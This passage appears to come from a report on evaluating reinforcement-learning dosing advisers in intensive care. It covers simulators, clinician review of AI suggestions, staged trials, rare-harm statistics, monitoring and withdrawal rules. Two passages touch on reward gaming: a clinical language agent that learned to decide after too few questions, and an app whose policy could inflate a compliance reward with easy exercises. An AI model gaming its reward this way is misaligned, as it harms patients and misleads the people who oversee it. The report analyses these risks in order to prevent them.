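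These advantages required a lot of data. The deep Q-network was the first to overtake standard care, at 2,048 patients, and did worse than random treatment with fewer than 256. Trials of this type randomise patients repeatedly during treatment, and the largest real one that Hargrave and colleagues found had 2,876 patients. The kind of data also mattered. In the first disease, the deep Q-network scored 77 when trained on the randomised trial but −60 when trained on records of standard care. Conservative Q-learning's score fell from 79 to 54. Most hospital records resemble the standard-care data, because doctors choose the treatment they expect to work.

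Hargrave and colleagues expect methods to perform even worse in real medicine because real diseases are more complicated. This is plausible, and real records add confounding. But the size of the errors depends on the set-up, as they acknowledge, and may be smaller for a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to start vasopressin. EpiCare is therefore a strong reason to distrust unchecked estimates, but it can't be used to work out how large the error is in a particular sepsis study.

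### What MedGym found about timing and personalisation

Wang, Kawano and colleagues used MedGym to study whether a policy should choose the time of its next decision, and whether it should learn from one patient, a group of similar patients or the whole population. They tested policies on models of 70 patients left out of the group and population training. The table gives the average SOFA score after 96 hours, where lower is better, and the share of time with lactate below 4 mmol/L.

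| Policy learned from | Timing of decisions | Final SOFA | Time with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own model | Fixed | 5.63 | 97.5% |
| The patient's own model | Chosen by the policy | 5.87 | 96.0% |
| Similar patients | Fixed | 6.61 | 91.5% |
| Similar patients | Chosen by the policy | 6.55 | 88.4% |
| All training patients | Fixed | 7.34 | 89.2% |
| All training patients | Chosen by the policy | 7.28 | 89.4% |

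Letting the group policy choose its timing slightly improved the final SOFA score but reduced the time with safe lactate. The team concludes that effectiveness and safety need separate measurements. That advice is sound, but this difference is too small to prove it, because the time with safe lactate varied widely between patients (standard deviations of about 13 to 29 percentage points) and the team trained each policy only once.

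The large advantage of the individual policies should be interpreted more cautiously. Each policy was trained and tested on the same patient model, so part of the advantage may come from exploiting that model's errors. The team treats these policies as an ideal reference, not as something a hospital could use, because a new patient would have no complete record to train on.

The models' accuracy is also modest. Normalised squared error is usually defined so that always predicting the patient's average would score 1. For one test patient whom the paper presents in detail, the error was 0.85 for the population model, 0.78 for the group model and 0.31 for the patient's own model, which had already been fitted to that patient's whole record.

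In a second version of MedGym, for acute low blood pressure, the safety measure missed the hazard of raising pressure too far. The target was a mean arterial pressure of 65 to 80 mmHg, but every reading above 65 counted as safe time. Under one group policy, pressure averaged 81, and the time spent above 80 did not count against the policy. Developers of vasopressor policies should count time above the range separately.

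### Searching for rare failures

Simulated patients can't be harmed, so a developer can test faults that no ethics committee would allow in a trial. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists lost sensor data, large calibration errors, communication failures, unannounced meals and wrong carbohydrate estimates. For the vasopressor adviser, the list might include an arterial line at the wrong height, a lactate result that arrives two hours late and an infusion that runs out.

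Random simulation is a slow way to find rare failures. If a fault causes severe low glucose once in 10,000 days, the developer needs about 30,000 simulated days for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At two seconds per simulated day, this takes about 17 hours, but a failure 100 times rarer would take over two months.

Simulating the fault deliberately and then correcting for its rarity is quicker than simulating days at random. Suppose a sensor fails on one day in 1,000. The developer simulates 1,000 days that all include a failure, and glucose falls dangerously low on 40 of them. Multiplying 40 in 1,000 by 1 in 1,000 gives a rate of 4 in 100,000 days. Random simulation would have needed about a million days to produce as many sensor failures.

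The developer can also use a search program to choose the disturbances. The program tries combinations of late results, sensor errors and changes in the patient, keeps those that bring the policy closest to failure, and varies them further. It should favour likely combinations, or it will keep returning implausible ones, such as five faults in the same minute. Clinicians then have to review each failure, because some will come from errors in the simulator rather than the policy.

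### Testing in several simulators

A policy that exploits one simulator's errors is likely to do worse in a simulator with different errors. For instance, the insulin controller of Singh and colleagues kept glucose in range in a simple model but not in a more detailed one. Insulin researchers can choose from several simulators, including UVA/Padova, one from Oregon that models exercise, and others from Cambridge and Medtronic. A developer should report the worst result as well as the average, since nobody knows which simulator is most accurate.

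Agreement between simulators means little unless they are independent. *ICU-Sepsis* and the sepsis version of MedGym both come from MIMIC-III, so they reflect the same hospital's practices and lack the same information. Doing well in both is closer to passing one test than two. *DTR-Bench* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) offers four simulators for different treatments. These can show whether a learning algorithm works on more than one problem, but testing a particular sepsis policy requires competing models of sepsis.

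### Language-model agents and simulated patients

Researchers also use simulated patients to train language models that question a patient before recommending anything. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical model on repeat prescriptions, urgent diagnosis and dose adjustment. The model lost reward for each question it asked, and when only the final decision earned a reward, it often learned to decide too early. In one case of abdominal pain it chose an action after a single finding, although the best strategy was to gather four. Extra reward for informative questions improved the average result in diagnosis, but the test set contained only two high-risk cases, too few to establish safety. The simulated patients also answered every request accurately, unlike real people. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical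 knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people. The language models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases on their own, but people who used the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent. Tests with simulated patients did not predict this failure. Newer models may do better, but developers still can't assume that success with simulated users will carry over to real ones.

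### Which claims a simulator can support

Simulator results are most convincing when a policy fails. If the vasopressor adviser leaves a virtual patient's mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for four reviews, and clinicians agree that the patient and the sequence of events are realistic, the developer has found a fault, even if the simulator is wrong about much else. Frost and colleagues used UVA/Padova in this way to find faults in policies that had looked good on resampled records. The absence of failures is much weaker evidence that a policy is safe, because the simulator may lack the process that would have caused one.

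A developer can also use a simulator to choose between designs. If the developer tests two versions of the adviser on the same virtual patients with the same faults, some of the simulator's errors affect both equally and cancel out. The comparison is unfair if only one version learned in that simulator, as when a learned policy is compared with a simple rule from a guideline. The developer should then compare them in a simulator that wasn't used to develop either one.

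Simulated results can also guide the limits for a first trial. Suppose that changes of 0.15 micrograms per kilogram per minute push the most sensitive virtual patients above 100 mmHg, but changes of 0.10 don't. The developer could start the trial with a limit of 0.10, or lower to allow for the simulator's uncertainty, and require a nurse to check the pressure within minutes of each change. If the simulator overstates the risk, the limit will make the response to low blood pressure slower than necessary, but the trial's doctors can correct this.

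Simulation can't establish the rate of harm in real patients. The adviser's safety argument allows one harmful dose per 1,000 patient-days. If 10,000 simulated patient-days pass without a harmful dose, the usual 95 per cent upper limit is 0.3 per 1,000, which is below the target but accounts only for chance among simulated patients. It doesn't allow for complications or sensor faults that the simulator leaves out, or for a doctor who misreads the screen. More simulated days without a harmful dose would lower the limit without making the adviser safer.

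## Testing with clinicians and then with patients

Past records and simulators test the doses that a policy would choose. In a hospital, the doctor sees the policy's suggestion and may accept, change or ignore it before prescribing. The deployed system is therefore the policy together with the people who use it. However good its policy is, the vasopressor adviser won't help patients if doctors accept its rate only when it matches the one they already had in mind. If they accept every rate, patients will also receive the bad ones.

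Good results on past data may not hold in tests with clinicians and patients. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) cites an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes once deployed.

### How advice changed prescriptions

In their 2023 experiment, Nagendran and colleagues measured how much the AI Clinician's advice changes doctors' prescriptions. On a computer, 86 intensive-care doctors each worked through 16 patient cases, the first four for practice, spending about 80 seconds on each. For each case, they chose a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose for the next hour. Some cases showed only the patient's data. Others also showed the doses that past doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with an explanation. Different doctors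 saw the same patient with different information, so the team could compare their prescriptions for that patient.

| Information added | Difference in fluid (mL per hour) | Difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Past doctors' doses | 70 (*p* = 0.87) | 0.04 (*p* = 0.20) |
| AI Clinician's doses | 90 (*p* = 0.002) | 0.05 (*p* = 0.010) |
| AI Clinician's doses with explanation | 85 (*p* = 0.007) | 0.05 (*p* = 0.002) |

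The AI Clinician's advice clearly influenced the doctors, but the table probably overstates the effect. This is because the team counted differences in either direction as positive, and doctors vary so widely in treating sepsis that two groups given no advice would also have differed.

Adding the explanation made no substantial difference. It listed the five measurements in which the patient was closest to the average of her cluster, which showed why the AI Clinician had assigned her to that state. It didn't explain why the dose was right for patients in that state, which a doctor would need to know to challenge it. The doctors rated these explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher were no more likely to follow the advice. A developer who wants to know whether an explanation affects treatment therefore has to measure doses rather than rely on a satisfaction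 questionnaire.

The suggestions also changed how much doctors' prescriptions differed from one another, which the average doesn't show. Prescriptions became more varied when the suggested dose was higher than usual practice and more alike when it was lower. An adviser that often suggests more noradrenaline than doctors normally give could therefore make treatment in a unit less consistent. The experiment can't show whether any of these changes would have helped patients, since nobody knows the right dose for each case.

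### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

For the 2025 study, Festor and colleagues built a more realistic test. They put 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated unit with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, and then saw a suggestion on a screen. The doctor could revise the prescription and ask for senior help. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the suggested dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

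The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves. Each doctor received four safe suggestions and two unsafe ones. Unsafe meant an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe suggestions (95 per cent interval 75 to 91) and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92 per cent for unsafe suggestions, but that figure also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion. A senior colleague would probably have rejected the dose, but at night that colleague may be busy with another patient. The lower figure is better for a safety case unless the hospital can guarantee that a senior colleague will review the dose before it is given.

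A suggested dose can also influence a doctor who stops it. After an unsafe suggestion, doctors changed their own vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. Unsafe suggestions were further from what doctors had first prescribed, which explains much of the gap. Relative to that distance, unsafe suggestions influenced doctors about as much as safe ones did. The doctors who changed their dose most tended to ask for a second opinion, which offers some protection. A test of the vasopressor adviser should still record both whether doctors accept the suggestion and the dose they finally prescribe.

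The 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses gave usable data looked at the adviser's screen 37 per cent more often when the suggestion was unsafe. But they didn't look more at the explanations, or go back to the chart and the monitor to find out what was wrong. They seem to have recognised a bad dose by comparing it with their own. If so, review works best when the doctor has already chosen a dose, and a hospital could require doctors to choose one before the screen shows any advice.

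The "nurse" also tried to persuade each doctor to change their decision about one unsafe dose. Two of the 38, both junior, gave in and let the dose run.

### How much protection review gives

The vasopressor adviser's safety argument allows one harmful dose to reach a patient in every 6,000 suggestions, or 1,000 patient-days. If doctors stop 83 per cent of harmful doses, the policy can make about six harmful suggestions in 6,000, or 1 in 1,000, and stay within this limit. If they stop 75 per cent, the lower end of the interval, it can make only four, or 1 in 1,500. To support these rates with 95 per cent confidence, the verification team would need about 3,100 independent suggestions without a harmful one in the first case and 4,500 in the second. If doctors stopped 90 per cent, the team would need 1,800.

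Even 75 per cent may be too optimistic for a real unit. The doctors in the simulation had no time pressure and knew that nobody had tested the system on patients. A third of the suggestions were unsafe, so they had reason to stay alert. A doctor who has seen 900 sensible rates in a row will probably check the next one less carefully. The unsafe doses were also extreme, so they were probably easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10 per cent correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. How often doctors stop bad advice therefore depends heavily on the task, so the developer has to measure it for this adviser, in this unit, with the policy's own mistakes.

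Review by doctors can also block safe doses. If doctors stopped 29 per cent of safe doses, they would reject about 1,740 safe suggestions in 1,000 patient-days while stopping five harmful ones. Some of those rejections would be harmless differences of opinion. But if the policy is better than usual care, each rejection may lose some of the policy's benefit, and the effect measured in a trial will be smaller than an estimate that assumes doctors always follow the advice.

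### Four stages of exposure

A developer can limit the number of patients at risk by introducing the adviser in stages. The hypothetical plan below is for a unit that averages five eligible patients at a time, each of whom stays eligible for four days. That comes to about 450 patients a year and 30 suggestions a day.

| Stage | Condition for starting | Reason to stop | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
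| Silent running for three months, about 110 patients | The policy has passed verification and simulator tests | The adviser would have shown a rate that breaks a requirement, or inputs are missing or late at more than 5% of reviews | Data faults, odd doses, and how often the adviser has nothing to show |
| Limited advice for 50 patients, in the daytime, with a senior doctor present | Independent doctors found no harmful rate in the silent results, and the unit's doctors stopped enough wrong doses in a simulation | Advice leads to a harmful dose, or four patients have a serious complication | Misread screens, changes in doctors' own doses, and very common harms |
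| Randomised trial in several hospitals | The earlier stages found no unresolved fault, and the expected benefit justifies a trial | Deaths or complications cross a limit set in advance by an independent committee | An effect on survival, and fairly common harms |
| Wider use, one unit at a time | The trial found a benefit, and each new unit has completed its own silent running | Any of the conditions for withdrawal | Rare harms and gradual changes |

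In *silent running*, the policy receives live patient data and calculates a dose, but nobody treating the patient sees the dose. Its main use is to find differences between the live data and the records the policy learned from. For example, a research database often lists a lactate result under the time the blood was taken, but a live system shows the result only when the laboratory has finished, perhaps 40 minutes later. The team can find such differences by saving exactly what the policy received at noon and comparing it with what the record for noon contains a week later.

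Like past records, silent running covers only the states that the doctors' treatment produces, so it can't show what the policy's doses would do to patients. It also can't show how doctors would respond to the policy's advice, because they don't see it. The team also needs a rule for emergencies. If the silent output shows that a patient has had a blood pressure of 48 for an hour with no vasopressor, somebody should call the bedside staff, even though the call affects the study.

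*Limited advice* is the first stage at which patients can be harmed, so the team needs to calculate its stopping rule. Suppose 2 per cent of patients have a serious complication under usual care. Among 50 patients, the team would expect one case. A rule that pauses the study at four cases would cause a false alarm only about 2 per cent of the time. If the adviser raised the true rate to 10 per cent, the rule would pause the study about three times in four. If the adviser doubled the rate to 4 per cent, the rule would pause the study only about one time in seven. Passing this stage therefore makes a very large increase in harm unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

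A *randomised trial* can measure the combined effect of the policy and the doctors, because chance decides which patients' doctors receive advice. But a doctor who treats patients in both groups may learn from the adviser and use the lesson on patients without it, which makes the groups more alike. The trial can avoid this by randomising whole units, or weeks within a unit. Patients in the same unit or week tend to have similar outcomes, however, so the trial needs more of them, by a factor of

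$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of patients in each unit or week, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcome that lies between units or weeks. With *m* = 50 and ρ = 0.02, the factor is about 2. The earlier example needed about 3,400 patients to detect a rise in survival from 76 to 80 per cent, so this version would need about 6,700.

At 450 patients a year, the adviser's own unit would take more than seven years to supply even the 3,400 patients. The trial therefore needs other hospitals, which the statement of intended use excludes. A narrow intended use makes the early evidence easier to collect, but the developer has to widen the intended use and repeat silent running in every new hospital before a trial can test whether the adviser saves lives.

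### RL-DITR and the fall in glucose

Wang and colleagues tested the insulin-dosing system RL-DITR in a similar sequence, but did not reach a randomised trial. They trained it on the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. One part of the system predicts a patient's glucose, and the other chooses insulin doses by trying them on the first.

The team first compared its doses with those of 15 doctors on 40 past patients, using the consensus of three specialists as the reference.

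| Who chose the dose | Average distance from the specialists' dose (units of insulin) |
|---|---|
| Junior doctors | 1.46 |
| Intermediate doctors | 1.27 |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 |
| Senior doctors | 0.95 |

In a second set of 40 cases from another hospital, specialists preferred RL-DITR's plan to the treating doctor's about 64 per cent of the time, without knowing which was which. The team then connected the system to live hospital data, and endocrinologists judged 40 of its plans at the bedside. When they repeated the review at least two weeks later, the share they adopted had risen to 77.5 per cent. The paper interprets the increase as growing trust. But that trust grew before anyone had measured the system's effect on patients, so it isn't evidence that the advice was good. The increase could equally be an early sign of automation bias.

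The trial treated 16 patients for up to five days. A doctor confirmed the insulin plan twice a day, and doctors adopted 90.2 per cent of the recommendations. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and the share of time patients spent between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L rose from 61 to 86 per cent. The share of time below 3.9 mmol/L hardly changed, from 1.2 to 1.3 per cent. The hospital served standard meals, and the trial excluded patients who were due for surgery or had certain acute complications of diabetes, so glucose was easier to control than on many wards.

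It is hard to tell whether the trial confirmed the estimates made before it, because those estimates were in different units. The off-policy estimate was in reward points, the doses were in units of insulin, and the specialists gave ratings. The glucose predictions had an average error of 2.1 mmol/L for past patients at the training hospitals and 2.3 mmol/L elsewhere, but the paper doesn't report a forecast for the 16 trial patients.

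The most useful comparison is with the improvement that the team expected from clinicians without the system. To calculate the trial's size, the team appears to have assumed that glucose would start at 11 mmol/L and fall by 2.5 when clinicians adjusted the insulin. With RL-DITR, it started at 11.1 and also fell by 2.5. This result gives no reason to think that the system's doses are better than doctors' doses. A system that matches doctors could still be valuable if it saves them time, and the doctors rated it 4.5 out of 5 for that.

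A later trial could test the estimates properly with little extra work. Before the first dose, the team would record a forecast of each patient's average glucose under the system and under usual care. Afterwards it would compare each set of forecasts with the results in the group randomised to that treatment.

### Brain stimulation and pelvic-floor training

The other two prospective trials in the review by Frost and colleagues are just as small, and the three tested their policies on 36 people in total.

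*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy that controlled an implanted device that sends electrical pulses into the brain. Ordinary devices stimulate at a fixed strength, which drains the battery and can cause side effects such as slurred speech. The policy reset the strength every two seconds, based on brain activity from the previous 20 seconds. It could never exceed the strength the patient's clinicians had chosen.

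Four patients tested the policies during monthly visits, in closely supervised sessions of 5 to 20 minutes, with a session of ordinary stimulation between any two policy sessions. The policies used 20 to 55 per cent less energy. In most comparisons the team found no significant difference in tremor, hand movement, brain activity or the patients' own ratings, and concluded that the treatment worked about as well. That conclusion is less well supported than the finding on energy, because a few short sessions can easily miss a worsening. To show that a new treatment is no worse, researchers have to say in advance how much worsening would matter and rule out a worsening that large. Short sessions also can't reveal harm that builds up over weeks.

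This trial did check retrospective estimates against results in patients. Before each visit, Gao and colleagues used data from past sessions to estimate how well each candidate policy would do, then used the estimates to choose which to test. They report that the estimates predicted and ranked the real results accurately. Their data suited this much better than hospital records would, because a program had set the strength at random in the early sessions, within a range chosen for safety. The data therefore covered many different strengths, and no doctor's hidden reasons had influenced which were used. Nobody could collect such data for noradrenaline by setting the rate at random across its whole range.

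The third trial, *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested a phone app on 16 men who leaked urine after prostate surgery. The app adjusted their pelvic-floor exercises, drinking and toilet schedules for three months, and clinicians reviewed its less certain recommendations. The median number of leaks fell from seven to four a day. The trial had no comparison group, and 11 of the men had had surgery within the previous three months, when many patients improve anyway.

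The app's reward was based mainly on whether the men kept to their training, and didn't include leakage directly. The designers chose this reward for safety, because leakage responds slowly and differently in each patient. But a policy can raise such a reward by recommending exercises that are easy to complete, whether or not they help. The paper also states that the app never explores in patients, but describes it as occasionally trying an action other than the best one. A safety case would have to establish which is true, because an app that explores will sometimes give advice it estimates to be worse.

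### Oralytics and low-risk messages

Policies that learn while in use have a longer record outside hospitals. One example is Oralytics, a program for people at risk of dental disease. Twice a day, its algorithm decides whether to send a phone message encouraging brushing, and it learns from brushing data recorded by an electronic toothbrush. Anna Trella and colleagues developed the algorithm and deployed it in a clinical trial that began in 2023.

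Their design deals with several problems that also affect treatment policies. The algorithm chooses at random whether to send a message and always leaves some chance of either, so people in similar situations can be treated differently. Researchers know the probability each time, which makes later estimates of the messages' effect much more reliable than estimates from hospital records. The team also monitored the algorithm automatically during the trial and prepared fallback methods, so that participants would still receive a reasonable schedule of messages if data didn't arrive or an update failed.

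A hospital could copy this monitoring, but the success of Oralytics is very weak evidence that a dosing policy is safe. A badly timed message is an annoyance that people can ignore, while a wrong noradrenaline rate can kill within minutes. Oralytics also gets data on whether someone brushed within hours, whereas it may take weeks to know whether a sepsis patient survived. And a messaging program can safely stop sending messages for a while, since missing a few does little harm, but there is no equally safe default for a patient who depends on a vasopressor.

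### How many patients it takes to rule out a rare harm

None of these trials was large enough to detect rare harm. If a treatment seriously harms a proportion *p* of patients, the chance that *n* independent patients all escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

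This is the *rule of three*. The table uses the exact formula, which gives slightly lower limits than 3/*n* in small groups.

| Patients, none seriously harmed | Upper 95% limit on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 patients with no serious harm. If one patient is seriously harmed, the number rises to about 4,700. At 450 patients a year, the adviser's unit would need almost seven years to reach 3,000.

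A safe adviser could also fail this test. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, the chance of seeing no harm in 3,000 patients would be only 22 per cent. A developer who wants a good chance of passing needs a much safer system or a much larger study.

The adviser's target is set in patient-days, but days from the same patient aren't independent, so 3,000 days from 750 patients provide less information than one day from each of 3,000 patients.

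Many patients with septic shock die or have complications whatever their doctors do, so a study of 3,000 of them will never be free of serious harm. The rule of three then applies only if an expert panel can decide which harms the advice caused, and a panel can easily miss the harm done by too low a dose in a patient who was already dying. The alternative is to compare complication rates between randomised groups. A trial needs about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 3 per cent.

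A trial designed to measure survival will not establish how often a policy causes rare harms. Verification and shields are needed to control the harms that the developer can foresee, and monitoring after deployment is needed to look for the rest.

### Monitoring after deployment

Deaths are the outcome that matters most, but death rates are slow to reveal harm. The unit in the example treats about 37 eligible patients a month. If 24 per cent normally die, the monthly rate can vary from about 10 to 38 per cent by chance alone. Over a year it can still vary by about 4 percentage points either way, so the adviser could cause nine extra deaths a year, a rise of 2 points, without the increase being clearly distinguishable from chance. The hospital therefore also needs measures that would reveal harm sooner.

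The first things to monitor are the *inputs*, because they can change overnight. A new laboratory machine may give slightly higher lactate readings than the old one, or a software update may change the units of a dose. Each week the hospital can compare the distribution of every input, and the share of missing values, with those from silent running. It should do the same for the suggested rates and the number of shield interventions. Even if the shield blocks every bad dose, a sudden rise in interventions means that the policy, its data or its patients have changed.

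*Overrides*, decisions in which the doctor prescribes something other than what the policy advised, are harder to interpret. In the simulation, doctors stopped more than a quarter of the safe doses, so a high override rate doesn't show that a policy is wrong. A change in the rate is more informative. The rate may rise because the advice has got worse or because new doctors have joined the unit, and it may fall because the advice has improved or because doctors have stopped checking it. To find out which, the hospital can ask for a one-tap reason with each override and have independent doctors review a random sample of accepted and rejected doses. It can't deliberately show wrong doses to doctors treating real patients, but it can repeat the simulator test every year to see whether doctors still stop as many wrong doses.

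*Changes in practice* can make a policy outdated even if its software stays the same. If the unit adopts a protocol for starting vasopressin earlier, its patients will need less noradrenaline, and a rate of 0.20 will indicate a sicker patient than it did in the training data. The adviser may underestimate how ill that patient is. The hospital should tell the developer about new protocols, drugs and monitors before introducing them, and then return the adviser to silent running until somebody has checked its doses under the new conditions.

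Once every doctor uses the adviser, the hospital also loses its comparison with usual care. If survival improves by 2 percentage points, the hospital can't tell whether the adviser or a better antibiotic protocol was responsible. It could turn the adviser off for a few randomly chosen weeks, provided doctors still consider usual care acceptable. Those weeks would also show whether doctors can still dose noradrenaline well on their own.

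### Conditions for withdrawal

The hospital should write down the conditions for withdrawal before the adviser goes live, because people who have invested in a system will find reasons to keep it running. For the vasopressor adviser, any of these invented conditions would switch it off the same day:

- The adviser shows a rate that breaks a safety requirement.
- A harmful dose reaches a patient, and the first review can't rule out the advice as a cause.
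- An important input is wrong or out of date for more than one patient.
- Doctors regularly use the adviser in emergencies, which its intended use excludes.

Slower changes call for a review with a deadline. Examples might be an override rate outside its usual range for two months, or a simulator test in which doctors stop fewer than 75 per cent of harmful doses. If the hospital has no satisfactory explanation by the deadline, it should switch the adviser off. Otherwise a warning could remain unresolved for a year while the adviser keeps influencing treatment.

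One named person on each shift needs the authority to switch the adviser off without asking the developer. The infusion pumps would keep running at the rates doctors had set, since the adviser doesn't control them. But a doctor who has relied on its suggestions for two years may be slower or less confident without them, so the unit should practise working without the adviser, as hospitals do for power cuts.
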